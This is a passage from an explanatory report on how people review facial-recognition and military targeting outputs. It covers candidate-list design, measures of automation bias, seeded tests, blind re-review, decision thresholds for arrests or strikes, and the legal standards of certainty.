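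Shorter candidate lists reduce mistakes. *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition* (Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson, 2018) found that people given lists of 100 faces picked more wrong faces and found fewer of the right ones than people given shorter lists. They were also slower and less confident, whether they were novices or experienced reviewers. People who found the right face generally did so quickly, and those who didn't seem to have gone on to guess. The analyst in Robert Williams's case had two lists of 243 candidates, which gave many opportunities to guess.

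Shortening a list of candidates can remove the right person. This should be rare with clear photographs, since the right person nearly always came first in the National Physical Laboratory's test. With a blurred image the right person may rank much lower, so the list's length should depend on image quality, as in the conformal lists described earlier.

### "None of these"

Every list needs a way to reject all the candidates, but offering one is not enough. Stewart and Kukucka's participants could choose "none of them", but only a quarter did so in the first task, where it was the right answer. Stewart and Kukucka suggest borrowing two practices from eyewitness lineups. One is to remind reviewers that the culprit may be absent. The other is to show the faces one at a time, so that reviewers don't just choose whoever looks most like the probe.

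Rewording the response buttons probably won't help much. In *Decision Framing in Facial Image Comparison*, Baker and Bindemann (2025) paired "same" with "different", with "not same" and with an option to go on to the next trial. They found no evidence that the wording affected people's decisions, but changing the share of true matches from 50 to 80 per cent did affect them. If reviewers respond to how often matches occur, a screen could show them how often searches like theirs find the right person. It is unclear whether reading such a figure would work as well as experiencing it.

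Stewart and Kukucka also suggest adding faces of people who cannot be guilty, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. A reviewer who picks one of them has certainly made a mistake, whereas a wrong pick from an ordinary candidate list may go unnoticed. In *Face Matching Lineups*, Yuen (2024) used a similar arrangement for video evidence, placing the suspect's picture among pictures of five non-suspects.

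The extra faces must look as much like the culprit as the real candidates do, or reviewers will dismiss them at once. Software alone may not choose them well, so someone would have to check them by eye. Among the 16 mismatched pairs in Mueller and colleagues' study, the software's similarity scores agreed only weakly with people's ratings, so a face with a high similarity score may look obviously wrong to a person.

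### Bars and dots for soldiers

A soldier deciding whether to shoot has no time to read a list of candidate identities. The US Army is developing displays that would mark people in a soldier's field of view and estimate whether they are a threat. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) tested two ways of showing soldiers such an estimate in virtual reality.

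A figure in uniform walked towards the participant from 50 or 75 metres away, and the participant had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether he was a friend or an enemy. In the first condition, the figure had only a box around him. In the second, a bar above the box filled up as the estimated threat rose. In the third, a row of ten dots filled up in the same way, so 75 per cent appeared as eight filled dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

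The researchers chose dots because earlier studies had found that people understand "1 out of 10" better than a percentage, particularly if they are not good with numbers. They expected both displays to reduce mistakes and the dots to work best. They found little sign that either display changed the overall error rate among the 29 soldiers whose results they analysed.

The displays may have made soldiers less careful about whom they called an enemy. With only the box, soldiers were wrong about 18 per cent of the time when they called a distant figure in an unmixed uniform an enemy, and 38 per cent of the time when they called him a friend. With the dots, the error rates were about 33 per cent for "enemy" and 37 per cent for "friend". The bar also removed the difference.

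Because there were so few soldiers, the true error rate for "enemy" could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 34 per cent with the box and from 20 to 47 per cent with the dots. A programming mistake also delayed the response to distant figures by about a second. The result is still worrying, because soldiers relied on the estimate most when the figure was far away, which was also when the estimate was least accurate. They took 3.3 seconds on average to answer, so many probably didn't wait for the estimate to improve.

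A display that shows uncertainty can therefore still encourage someone to act too soon. It could avoid this by showing nothing until the estimate reaches a minimum reliability, though Gardony and colleagues did not test this.

Soldiers also need to know how often such a system raises false alarms. Designers usually set target-recognition systems to flag readily so that they miss few real targets, according to *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), a study in which people searched sonar images for mines. That may be sensible for mines, which a diver or a robot can inspect before anyone destroys them. But a soldier who sees "enemy" over a man's head, and doesn't know that the designers set this system the same way, will take the label as stronger evidence than it is.

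### Answering before the software

Someone with more time can judge first and see the machine's answer afterwards. Stewart and Kukucka draw this advice from linear sequential unmasking, a method used in other kinds of forensic work. Examiners who use it avoid irrelevant information, delay seeing relevant information that could bias them, and write down what they think before they see it.

In a face search, the reviewer would first compare the faces without seeing scores or ranks, then record an answer and their confidence in it. The system would then show the software's assessment. The reviewer could change the answer, but the system would keep both versions and the reason for any change. Ideally, a second reviewer who has not seen the first one's conclusion would repeat the comparison.

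Asking reviewers to answer before they see the software's score does not stop them deferring to it. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, people who had answered first still gave up many correct answers when the software was wrong. But recording the first answer lets a supervisor or a defence lawyer see when the score changed a reviewer's judgement, for example from "think different" to "definitely same". The force can also average the first answer with the software's, which often works better than letting the reviewer overrule the software.

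A reviewer's first answer may not be fully independent of the software, even when it is given before the software's output appears. Everyone in Mueller and colleagues' main experiments rated each pair before seeing the output. Yet within the first 40 or so pairs, the initial ratings of those who saw bare verdicts were leaning towards "match". If the verdicts caused this, seeing the software's answer after every case will gradually shift a reviewer's first answers on later cases towards the software's tendencies.

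None of these experiments measured how much working time judging first adds. Mueller and colleagues' volunteers made more than 320 judgements in about 22 minutes, or roughly four seconds each, but no one should compare faces in a criminal case that fast. UK forces run about 14,000 searches a month that return potential matches. If recording a first answer added five minutes to each, it would take nearly 1,200 hours a month, the work of about eight full-time staff across the country, which is little time for a check on 14,000 possible suspects.

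An analyst reviewing a role classification could read the phone records and write down a judgement before seeing the score. A soldier facing an approaching figure cannot do this, but most strikes on listed people are planned.

### A screen for one doubtful match

Suppose police have a frame from a shop camera with 20 pixels between the thief's pupils. They search a local gallery of 10,000 people and estimate a 40 per cent chance that the thief is in it. The three best candidates have likelihood ratios of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,000, and everyone else's is close to zero. The formula for searches described earlier gives a chance of about 21 per cent for the first candidate, 11 for the second and 4 for the third, and about 64 per cent that the thief is not in the gallery.

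The reviewer would see the following, in this order:

| On the screen | Basis |
|---|---|
| "Poor image. People comparing faces at this size are wrong more than a third of the time." | Merino and colleagues measured the error rate. The effect of the warning is untested. |
| "The person in the image may not be among these faces." | Stewart and Kukucka take this from eyewitness lineups. Untested on this screen. |
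| Six faces, one at a time in random order, with no names, scores or criminal records | Dror and Wertheim found that position affected fingerprint examiners, and Stewart and Kukucka that criminal records affected picks. An openly shuffled list of faces is untested. |
| Three of the six, unmarked, are lookalikes who died before the theft | Stewart and Kukucka propose this. Untested on this screen. |
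| Six possible answers for each face, from "definitely different" to "definitely same", and a final button for "none of these" | Mueller and colleagues used the six answers. Baker and Bindemann found no effect from the wording of simpler buttons. |
| "Answer saved. You can change it later, and the file will show both answers." | Keeps a first answer for averaging. It will not prevent deference, as Hua and colleagues' results show. |
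| "In 100 searches with results like these, face 4 would be the right person about 21 times, face 2 about 11 times and face 6 about 4 times. About 64 times, the right person would not be in the gallery." | Studies cited by Gardony and colleagues favour counts over percentages. Untested for face searches. |
| "These figures assume a 40 per cent chance that the person is in the gallery. They come from tests on shop-camera images with this version of the software." | A calibration can fail when the images or the software change. The effect of the note is untested. |
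| "This search compared faces only. Check where he was at the time of the theft." | Alibis could have prevented several of the known wrongful arrests. The effect of the reminder is untested. |
| A printed copy of all the figures, for the case file and any warrant application | Doubts about earlier matches disappeared when officers passed them on. Untested. |

The figures leave out the reviewer's own answer. The same misleading resemblance may have affected both that answer and the software's result, so multiplying them as independent evidence would overstate the case against face 4. A reviewer who had just marked that face "think same" would learn that the software also ranks it first among the candidates, but that the thief is still three times as likely to be someone who is not in the gallery.

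## How can deference to the machine be measured?

Suppose two reviewers, Carla and David, each check the same 200 flags, 10 of which are wrong. Carla rejects only those 10. David accepts all 10 and rejects 10 that are right. Both agree with the machine 95 per cent of the time, but Carla makes no mistakes and David makes 20. An agency that tracked only how often its reviewers agreed with the machine could not tell them apart.

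The agreement rate also doesn't distinguish people who follow the machine from people who would have given the same answer without it. Some researchers still use it to measure automation bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans to make parole decisions with recommendations from a simulated AI. They measured automation bias as the share of decisions that matched the recommendation, right or wrong. That share was 58.9 per cent with plain recommendations and 56.6 per cent when a chart also described the AI's supposed ethnic bias.

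Their other results allow a better measure than the agreement rate, which doesn't show how correct and incorrect advice each affect accuracy. The recommendations were right half the time by design, and people given plain recommendations made the right decision 59.4 per cent of the time. Combined with the agreement rate, this means people were right about 68 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 51 per cent when it was wrong. Without advice, they were right 60 per cent of the time. Correct advice therefore raised their accuracy by about 8 points, and incorrect advice lowered it by about 10.

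### Answers before and after advice

Researchers can measure deference more directly by having people answer once before they see the machine's answer and again afterwards. Of the 22 studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews, 20 used this method. The first answer, the machine's answer and the final answer can each be right or wrong, and the review lists the eight possible combinations. The table applies them to an invented reviewer who judges 200 pairs of faces with a machine that is right about 160 of them.

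| First answer | Machine | Final answer | Pairs | What the reviewer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 110 | Agreed throughout |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Abandoned a right answer the machine shared |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 15 | Kept a right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 15 | Gave up a right answer |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 35 | Accepted a correction |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 15 | Refused a correction |
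| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Found the right answer despite the machine |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Made the same mistake as the machine |

The reviewer was right about 70 per cent of the pairs at first and 80 per cent at the end, so the advice helped. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures reliance only in cases where the first answer and the machine's differ, because the others don't clearly show whether the person relied on it. Here there are 80 such cases. The simplest measure is how often the reviewer switched:

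switch fraction = switches to the machine's answer / first disagreements = 50 / 80 = 63%

This has the same flaw as the agreement rate, since it counts good and bad switches alike. Two separate scores avoid the problem:

relative AI reliance = corrections accepted / (corrections accepted + corrections refused) = 35 / 50 = 70%

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / (right answers kept + right answers given up) = 15 / 30 = 50%

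Relative AI reliance means little without relative self-reliance, and vice versa, because someone who always copies the machine scores 100 per cent on the first and 0 on the second, while someone who never changes an answer scores the reverse. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from language models, combines them by dividing the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. For this reviewer the result is 70 / 50, or 1.4, where 1 would mean no ability to tell good advice from bad. But a reviewer who followed 7 per cent of right advice and 5 per cent of wrong advice would also score 1.4, despite ignoring almost all of the machine's advice.

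An innocent person in the gallery has more reason to care how many of the machine's mistakes the reviewer accepts. In this example, the reviewer accepted 25 of the 40. Deference explains only 15 of those, because the reviewer had already made the other 10 mistakes alone. A warning not to trust the machine could therefore prevent at most 15 errors. Preventing the other 10 would take a reviewer who is better at matching faces.

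When people answer on a scale, researchers can measure how far they move. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes the usual measure, called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (machine's answer − first answer)

If a detective first thinks a match is 30 per cent likely, the software puts it at 90 per cent and the detective settles on 60, the weight given to the software's answer is 0.5, because the detective moved half of the way towards it. Ignoring the software would give 0 and adopting its answer would give 1. The measure becomes erratic when the detective's first estimate is close to the software's. A detective who moves from 88 to 92 after seeing the software's estimate of 90 has a weight of 2. Both answers must also be on the same scale, so a detective's probability can't be compared with a raw similarity score.

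Deference can also show up as a change in response bias, measured by c, which is how readily reviewers say "match". Suppose reviewers working alone say "match" for 70 per cent of true matches and 30 per cent of non-matches. When software has flagged every pair, the figures rise to 85 and 45 per cent. Sensitivity hardly changes, rising from about 1.0 to 1.2, but c falls from 0 to about −0.5, which means the flags have mainly made reviewers say "match" more often.

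If an agency knows the right answers, it could measure deference by comparing reviewers who see the software's flags with reviewers who don't, without recording a reviewer's initial answer for every case. If the software also labels pairs "different", the agency should calculate the bias measure c separately for pairs the software called matches and pairs it called non-matches. Otherwise, a reviewer who follows the software in both directions may appear unbiased, because the shifts toward "match" and "non-match" cancel out.

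### Comparison with an ideal reviewer

None of these scores shows how well the reviewer could have done. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same evidence and both answers. This decision-maker knows how often each answer is right in similar cases and always picks the one more likely to be right.

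Suppose the invented reviewer also marked each first answer "sure" or "unsure". In the 80 disagreements with the machine, the reviewer was sure 30 times and right in 22 of them, and unsure 50 times and right in only 8. An ideal reviewer would keep the sure answers and switch to the machine's answer when unsure. That would give 64 right answers among the 80 disagreements and 174 among all 200 pairs, or 87 per cent. The invented reviewer got 80 per cent, no better than the machine alone.

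Guo and colleagues split the shortfall into two parts. Let R be the ideal score, R₀ the score from always using whichever of the person and the machine is better overall, and B the reviewer's actual score. Let Rₘ be the best possible score for someone who follows the machine exactly as often as this reviewer does. Then:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

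Reliance loss comes from following the machine too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The real reviewer switched 50 times, as the ideal one would, so the reliance loss is zero. The discrimination loss is (87 − 80) / (87 − 80), or 100 per cent, so telling this reviewer to trust the machine less would be bad advice.

The scores can weight some errors more heavily than others. A police force could count a wrong match as ten times as bad as a missed one, and the ideal reviewer would then accept fewer matches.

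Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis found that people did follow it more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the reduction came from following it on the wrong questions. In a second experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal participant could barely have improved on its answers.

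The ideal is hard to calculate when every case is different. Guo and colleagues' main method treats the recorded outcomes as if the ideal reviewer could have known them, which makes real reviewers look worse than they should. Their conclusions held when they also tried a more cautious method that groups similar cases.

### Nine thousand adults and 236 cadets

The largest experiments on deference in a military setting used pictures of aircraft, not people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden.

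In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice supposedly came from either an AI or a human analyst, who had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this is because beginners know enough to be impressed by AI but too little to see its limits. The estimate for people with the most background rests on few people, since only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

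The curve also combines good and bad switches, so a high rate doesn't necessarily show bias. People who got every practice round wrong switched on AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores, but someone who is bad at a task has good reason to take help. A more informative result is that, among people who did poorly in practice, the share of switches that went from wrong to right rather than right to wrong rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

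Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
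| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as an adjusted share of easier rounds in which the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper gives two different sets of switching rates, but in both the cadets switched about 60 per cent as often as the public. They also followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. The adjusted figures are better than the 3.9 and 9.0 per cent figures, which understate the problem because they include rounds in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate could be about 4 to 12 per cent for cadets and 15 to 21 per cent for the public.

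Even the adjusted figures seem to include people who had no right answer to give up, because their first answer already matched the wrong advice. The cadets were better at the task in practice, so they probably had more right answers to give up. If so, the real gap is wider than the gap in the table.

Kahn and colleagues call the last row algorithm aversion and conclude that the cadets were as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice, but the counts don't support this. The advice was correct in about half the rounds, so 44 or 45 per cent of all rounds is about nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. Most of the cadets in those rounds had probably given the right answer already and had nothing to change. Relative AI reliance leaves those cases out, so it would have shown whether the cadets rejected correct advice.

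Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, 8.5 per cent of the time compared with 4.6. The public made almost no distinction. Paying attention to testing is sensible, and Kahn and colleagues take it as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But in this experiment the "extensively tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others, so favouring them could not have made the cadets more accurate.

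It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military education and training in AI may have helped, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The difference remained after they adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is some evidence against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. The cadets were also volunteers from a single academy, where about 45 per cent of those invited took part, and they took the survey three years after the public did.

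The results may not carry over to identifying people. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice by comparing the aircraft with a guide. Face matching has no such guide, and role classification may offer even less to check. The cadets were also students who faced no consequences for a mistake. Kahn and colleagues add that a military could order its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The officers who reportedly adopted Lavender's lists without checking had permission to do so, and a test of their personal bias would not have found the problem.

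### Random advice about whether to kill

People deferred much more in an experiment where they could not check the machine's advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. They then showed them eight aerial images for about two thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

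| | In the laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. People gave in at similar rates whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen, and whether it looked like a person or a machine. Those who thought the robot more intelligent were more likely to give in. People who changed their answers had started out less confident (about 50 out of 100) than people who stood firm (about 66).

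The two studies count differently, so these rates can't be compared directly with the much lower 23 per cent in Horowitz and Kahn's survey. Holbrook and colleagues counted only the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Horowitz and Kahn counted every round with advice, and since their advice was also right at random, it must have contradicted about half of the first answers. If people switched only when the advice contradicted them, switching in 23 per cent of all rounds means switching in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

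Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They didn't know how accurate it was and never learned whether they had been right. Those in the online experiment rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and anyone who believes that should usually defer. The only clue to the robot's accuracy was how often it disagreed with them. Participants were right 72 per cent of the time, so a perfect robot would have disagreed in only 28 per cent of rounds, but this one disagreed in half. Over 12 rounds, that is six disagreements instead of three or four, a difference few people would notice.

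Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend the task to model how the military identifies targets. The task measured memory for a symbol, whereas real analysts can usually go back to the evidence. The result is most relevant to a reviewer who sees only a score and a name, has no way to check them and never finds out what happened.

### Override rates and review times

Experiments that measure deference mostly test novices in a single session. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports that 20 of its 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and that few tracked how reliance changes over time. An agency that wants to know how its own reviewers behave has to measure them at work, where it usually doesn't know the right answers.

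The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of the machine's outputs that reviewers reject. A low rate can show that reviewers are missing errors. If 5 per cent of flags are wrong and reviewers reject only 1 per cent of all flags, they are missing at least four in five of the wrong ones. A higher rate does not by itself show that reviewers are catching errors, since David rejected 10 flags without catching any.

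In a police search without a threshold, the equivalent measure is how often reviewers reject the whole candidate list. If 60 per cent of searches are for people who are not in the gallery, a perfect reviewer would reject at least 60 of every 100 lists. A reviewer who rejects only 30 must have named the wrong person in at least 30 searches. The police can work this out without knowing which searches those were.

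Review time can also help measure deference. Nobody can read a month of phone records in 20 seconds, so a log full of 20-second approvals shows that the reviewers didn't read them. A ten-minute review is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have been reading carefully or doing something else. Recording whether the reviewer opened the underlying records is more informative than recording time alone. Comparing review times for hard and easy cases also helps, since a reviewer who spends the same time on a blurred face as on a sharp one may not be looking closely at either.

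### Seeded tests

A seeded test is a case with a known answer that an agency slips into a reviewer's normal work. Many airports test their X-ray screeners this way. Software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and a message reveals the test after the screener has responded or missed it.

For a face search, the tester could use a photograph of a volunteer who is not in the gallery, so that every candidate is wrong. The tester also needs to include some searches with a true match, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The wrong candidates should be as hard to reject as the software's real mistakes. Strangers to whom the software gave high scores are a good choice, like the pairs that Edakoth and colleagues used.

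Seeded tests become more necessary as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who sees one real mistake a year gets little practice at catching mistakes, and the agency gets almost no evidence about whether the reviewer can catch them.

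It takes many tests to show that a reviewer is reliable. If a reviewer had a 5 per cent chance of missing each seeded error, the chance of catching 60 in a row would be:

0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046

A reviewer who catches the errors in all 60 tests could still miss about 5 per cent of errors in the long run. When a reviewer misses none, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

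| Seeded errors, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If the reviewer misses three of the 60 seeded errors, the true miss rate could be as high as about 12 per cent. A reviewer who handles 20 cases a day, with one seeded error in every 50, would need 150 working days to reach 60. Pooling the results of 20 reviewers would cut this to less than two weeks, but it could hide a bad reviewer. With three tests each, nineteen perfect reviewers and one who accepts everything would catch 57 of the 60 errors.

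Seeding wrong matches more often would produce results sooner, but it would also change the miss rate being measured. Baker and Bindemann found that people adjust to how often matches occur, so reviewers who see a wrong match every day will probably look harder for the next one. That is a good reason to keep testing, but it also means that a unit that stops testing may miss more wrong matches than its measured rate suggests.

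Test cases with known answers are harder to plant for role classifications because few people's true roles are known. An agency could invent a file on a journalist whose travels and contacts resemble a courier's, or attribute a phone to the wrong brother, and see whether the analyst notices. This would test whether analysts read the records, but not whether they can tell real militants from other people, because the agency made up the evidence that reveals the answer.

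### When reviewers spot the test, or someone acts on it

Reviewers may learn to recognise the seeded test cases. A seeded case may have no investigating officer, an unusually clean photograph or a face that a colleague saw last month. The results then show how well reviewers spot tests, and reviewers may be careless with real cases. Tests are harder to spot at airports, because a screener sees a new bag every few seconds and has no case history to look up.

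An agency should tell its staff that some cases are tests, but not which ones. It can then occasionally ask reviewers to guess which recent cases were tests. If they guess much better than chance, the results are unreliable. Reviewers may also be recognizing the tests if they spend longer on them than on similar real cases. Dror and Wertheim's fingerprint study shows that tests can be concealed.

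The worse danger is that somebody acts on a seeded case. A false match planted in a police system links a real face to a real crime, and a reviewer who misses the error may pass the name to a detective before anyone can explain that it was a test. The software should therefore reveal the test as soon as the reviewer answers and block anyone from saving or sending the result. The photographs should come from volunteers who know the risk, and someone outside the unit should keep a list of tests, to be checked before any warrant application. The tester must delete the case afterwards, or it may turn up in a later search or in the training data for the next algorithm.

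These precautions aren't enough for a targeting system, because a reviewer might read out a location over the phone before pressing the button that reveals the test, and an air strike cannot be undone. A military should run seeded tests only on a separate copy of the system with no connection to weapons or to the people who order strikes. Analysts would then know they were in an exercise and might take more care than usual, so their real reviews may be worse than the test results suggest.

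### Blind re-review

An agency can learn something about deference without planting test cases, by giving a second reviewer a random sample of finished cases, including rejected ones. The second reviewer sees neither the machine's output nor the first reviewer's decision. If the first reviewer was deferring to the machine, the second should reject more of the accepted matches than if the first had judged independently.

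The comparison needs a baseline because careful people disagree too. Suppose blind reviewers reject 12 per cent of the matches that the original reviewers accepted. If two blind reviewers looking at the same pairs disagree 8 per cent of the time, the machine's influence may explain only a small part of the 12 per cent. A blind reviewer can also be misled by the same lookalike as the original reviewer, so their agreement doesn't prove that the match is right. Where a fingerprint, an alibi or a phone record later settles who the person was, the agency should check both reviewers' answers against it.

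The second reviewer of a face search will still know that software chose the candidates. To hide this, the agency could mix in pairs that people picked by eye. For role classifications, the blind analyst should get only the original records, because the summary written to justify the flag would reveal the machine's answer.

An experiment on randomly chosen live cases would give the clearest measure. In one case in ten, say, the reviewer would answer both before and after seeing the score. The agency could then calculate the switch fraction and the weight of advice for its own staff on real cases. It could also calculate how often staff were right to switch in cases whose true answers emerged later. Nothing false would enter the system, and the only burden would be a few extra minutes on each chosen case.

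### What agencies publish

No police force or military appears to publish how its reviewers perform on seeded tests, or how often they abandon a right answer after seeing the machine's. The British figures released so far cover searches and potential matches, but not how many of those matches reviewers rejected. The 90 per cent accuracy reported for Lavender is that of the machine's list, not of the people who checked it. Kahn and colleagues describe their 2026 study, which tested students, as the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population.

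Agencies may have internal figures on deference, and some have reasons to keep them secret. A military might not want an enemy to know how easily its analysts accept a false target. A police force has less reason for secrecy. It could publish the number of face searches it ran, the share in which the reviewer rejected every candidate, and the number of seeded errors its reviewers missed, without naming a suspect or revealing how to fool the software.

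## How sure must someone be before acting, and which rules enforce it?

Even with an accurate probability and a careful reviewer, someone must still decide whether the evidence is strong enough for an arrest or a strike. That depends on how bad it would be to act against the wrong person compared with leaving the right one alone.

### Weighing two mistakes

Suppose p is the probability that the flagged person is the right one, W is the harm of acting against the wrong person, and M is the harm of missing the right one. An officer who acts risks an expected harm of (1 − p) × W. An officer who does nothing risks p × M. Acting is better when:

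p × M > (1 − p) × W

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × M gives:

p / (1 − p) > W / M

The officer should therefore act only when the odds of being right exceed W / M, where W is the harm of a wrong action and M is the harm of a missed one. This is the same as requiring a probability above W / (W + M). If a wrong arrest is ten times as bad as a missed one, the officer needs odds better than ten to one, or a probability above 10/11, about 0.91. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English judge, used the same ratio when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer.

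| Harm of a wrong action, if a missed one counts as 1 | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 100 | 99% |

The first row explains why a weak match can justify a small, harmless step, such as spending an hour checking records. Robert Williams's complaint against Detroit, filed by the ACLU, quotes the city's former police chief James Craig as saying that the technology by itself would misidentify people "96 percent of the time". This figure comes from a remark rather than a measurement, but if a match is right only 4 per cent of the time, an arrest makes sense only if missing the culprit is more than 24 times as bad as arresting an innocent person.

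A strike can also harm bystanders, whether or not the target is the right man. If that harm is B, the probability needed rises to (W + B) / (W + M). With W at 10, M at 1 and B at 0.5, that probability is about 95 per cent. Once B is as large as M, even certainty about the target is not enough, because the strike would do at least as much harm as it prevents.

### When to look further

Officers can often check before they decide. Suppose a check always gives the right answer but does some harm, k, through delay or expense. Checking then does less expected harm than either acting immediately or doing nothing when p lies between k / M and 1 − k / W. If k is 0.05, W is 10 and M is 1, the officer should check whenever p is between 5 and 99.5 per cent. The 91 per cent rule applies only when the officer has no time or no way to find out more.

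Real checks make mistakes. Suppose a check confirms 90 per cent of correct identifications and 10 per cent of wrong ones, and the officer starts out 95 per cent sure. The expected harm is 0.5 from acting at once, 0.95 from doing nothing, and about 0.2 from checking first and following the result. Checking would stop being worthwhile only if the harm from delay rose from 0.05 to more than about 0.36, perhaps because the suspect was about to board a plane.

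If an officer starts out only 40 per cent sure, neither result of the same check would lead to an arrest. The starting odds are two to three, and a confirmation would multiply them by nine. That makes them six to one, still short of the ten to one required. The officer needs a better check or several independent ones. For example, a confirmation that multiplied the odds by 18 would raise them to 12 to one, which is enough to justify the arrest.

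By this reasoning, most of the known wrongful arrests were premature however strong the match was, because checking would have been so easy. The detective in Robert Dillon's case waited six months before applying for a warrant, so he had time to check. In a planned strike, a delay for checking may let the target leave. At sea, checking can mean boarding the boat. Just Security's *U.S. Boat Strike Campaign*, a list of questions for Congress, asks whether interdictions led by the Coast Guard would stop the drugs, as they had for years.

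### Who decides how bad each mistake is?

No algorithm can calculate W and M, because they are judgements about what matters. A legislature, a court or a commander can make these judgements openly. If none of them does, the software supplier may make them through its default threshold, probably without anyone noticing.

Suppose the vendor sets the threshold at a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and police arrest everyone who passes it. If the starting odds that a person is the culprit are 1 to 100, someone who barely passes has odds of 10 to 1. By arresting at those odds, the police are treating a wrong arrest as ten times as bad as missing the culprit. If a bigger gallery lowers the starting odds to 1 to 10,000, the same score leaves odds of 1 to 10, and the police are treating missing the culprit as ten times as bad as a wrong arrest, although nobody has changed the threshold or decided that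 innocent people matter less.

A police force could instead choose the ratio of harms and calculate the threshold:

likelihood ratio needed = (W / M) / odds before

For a ratio of ten and starting odds of 1 to 10,000, the answer is 100,000.

Existing thresholds imply such judgements too. If Lavender's list was right 90 per cent of the time, officers who approved everyone on it were acting as though killing the wrong man was at most nine times as bad as missing a militant, even before counting the man's family. When they ran short of targets and attacked people with lower scores, they lowered that figure, although a mistaken killing was no less harmful than before.

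Any threshold for making an arrest implies a judgment about how bad a night in jail is compared with an unsolved robbery, even if nobody states it. If policymakers don't make that judgment, whoever configures the software does. The two harms may not belong on the same scale, particularly since different people suffer them, and a person has rights that the public's gain from an arrest doesn't override. These are good reasons for the law to set a minimum level of certainty that no calculation can lower.

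### Legal standards without numbers

The main legal standards describe how sure someone must be in words, and none gives a percentage.

| Rule | What it governs | How sure one must be |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution | Arrests and searches in the United States | Probable cause |
| Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 | Arrests without a warrant in England and Wales | Reasonable grounds to suspect the person and to believe the arrest is necessary |
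| Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, Article 50 | Attacks in wars between states that have joined it | In case of doubt, treat the person as a civilian |
| US presidential guidance of 2013 | Strikes on terrorist targets outside "areas of active hostilities" | "Near certainty" |

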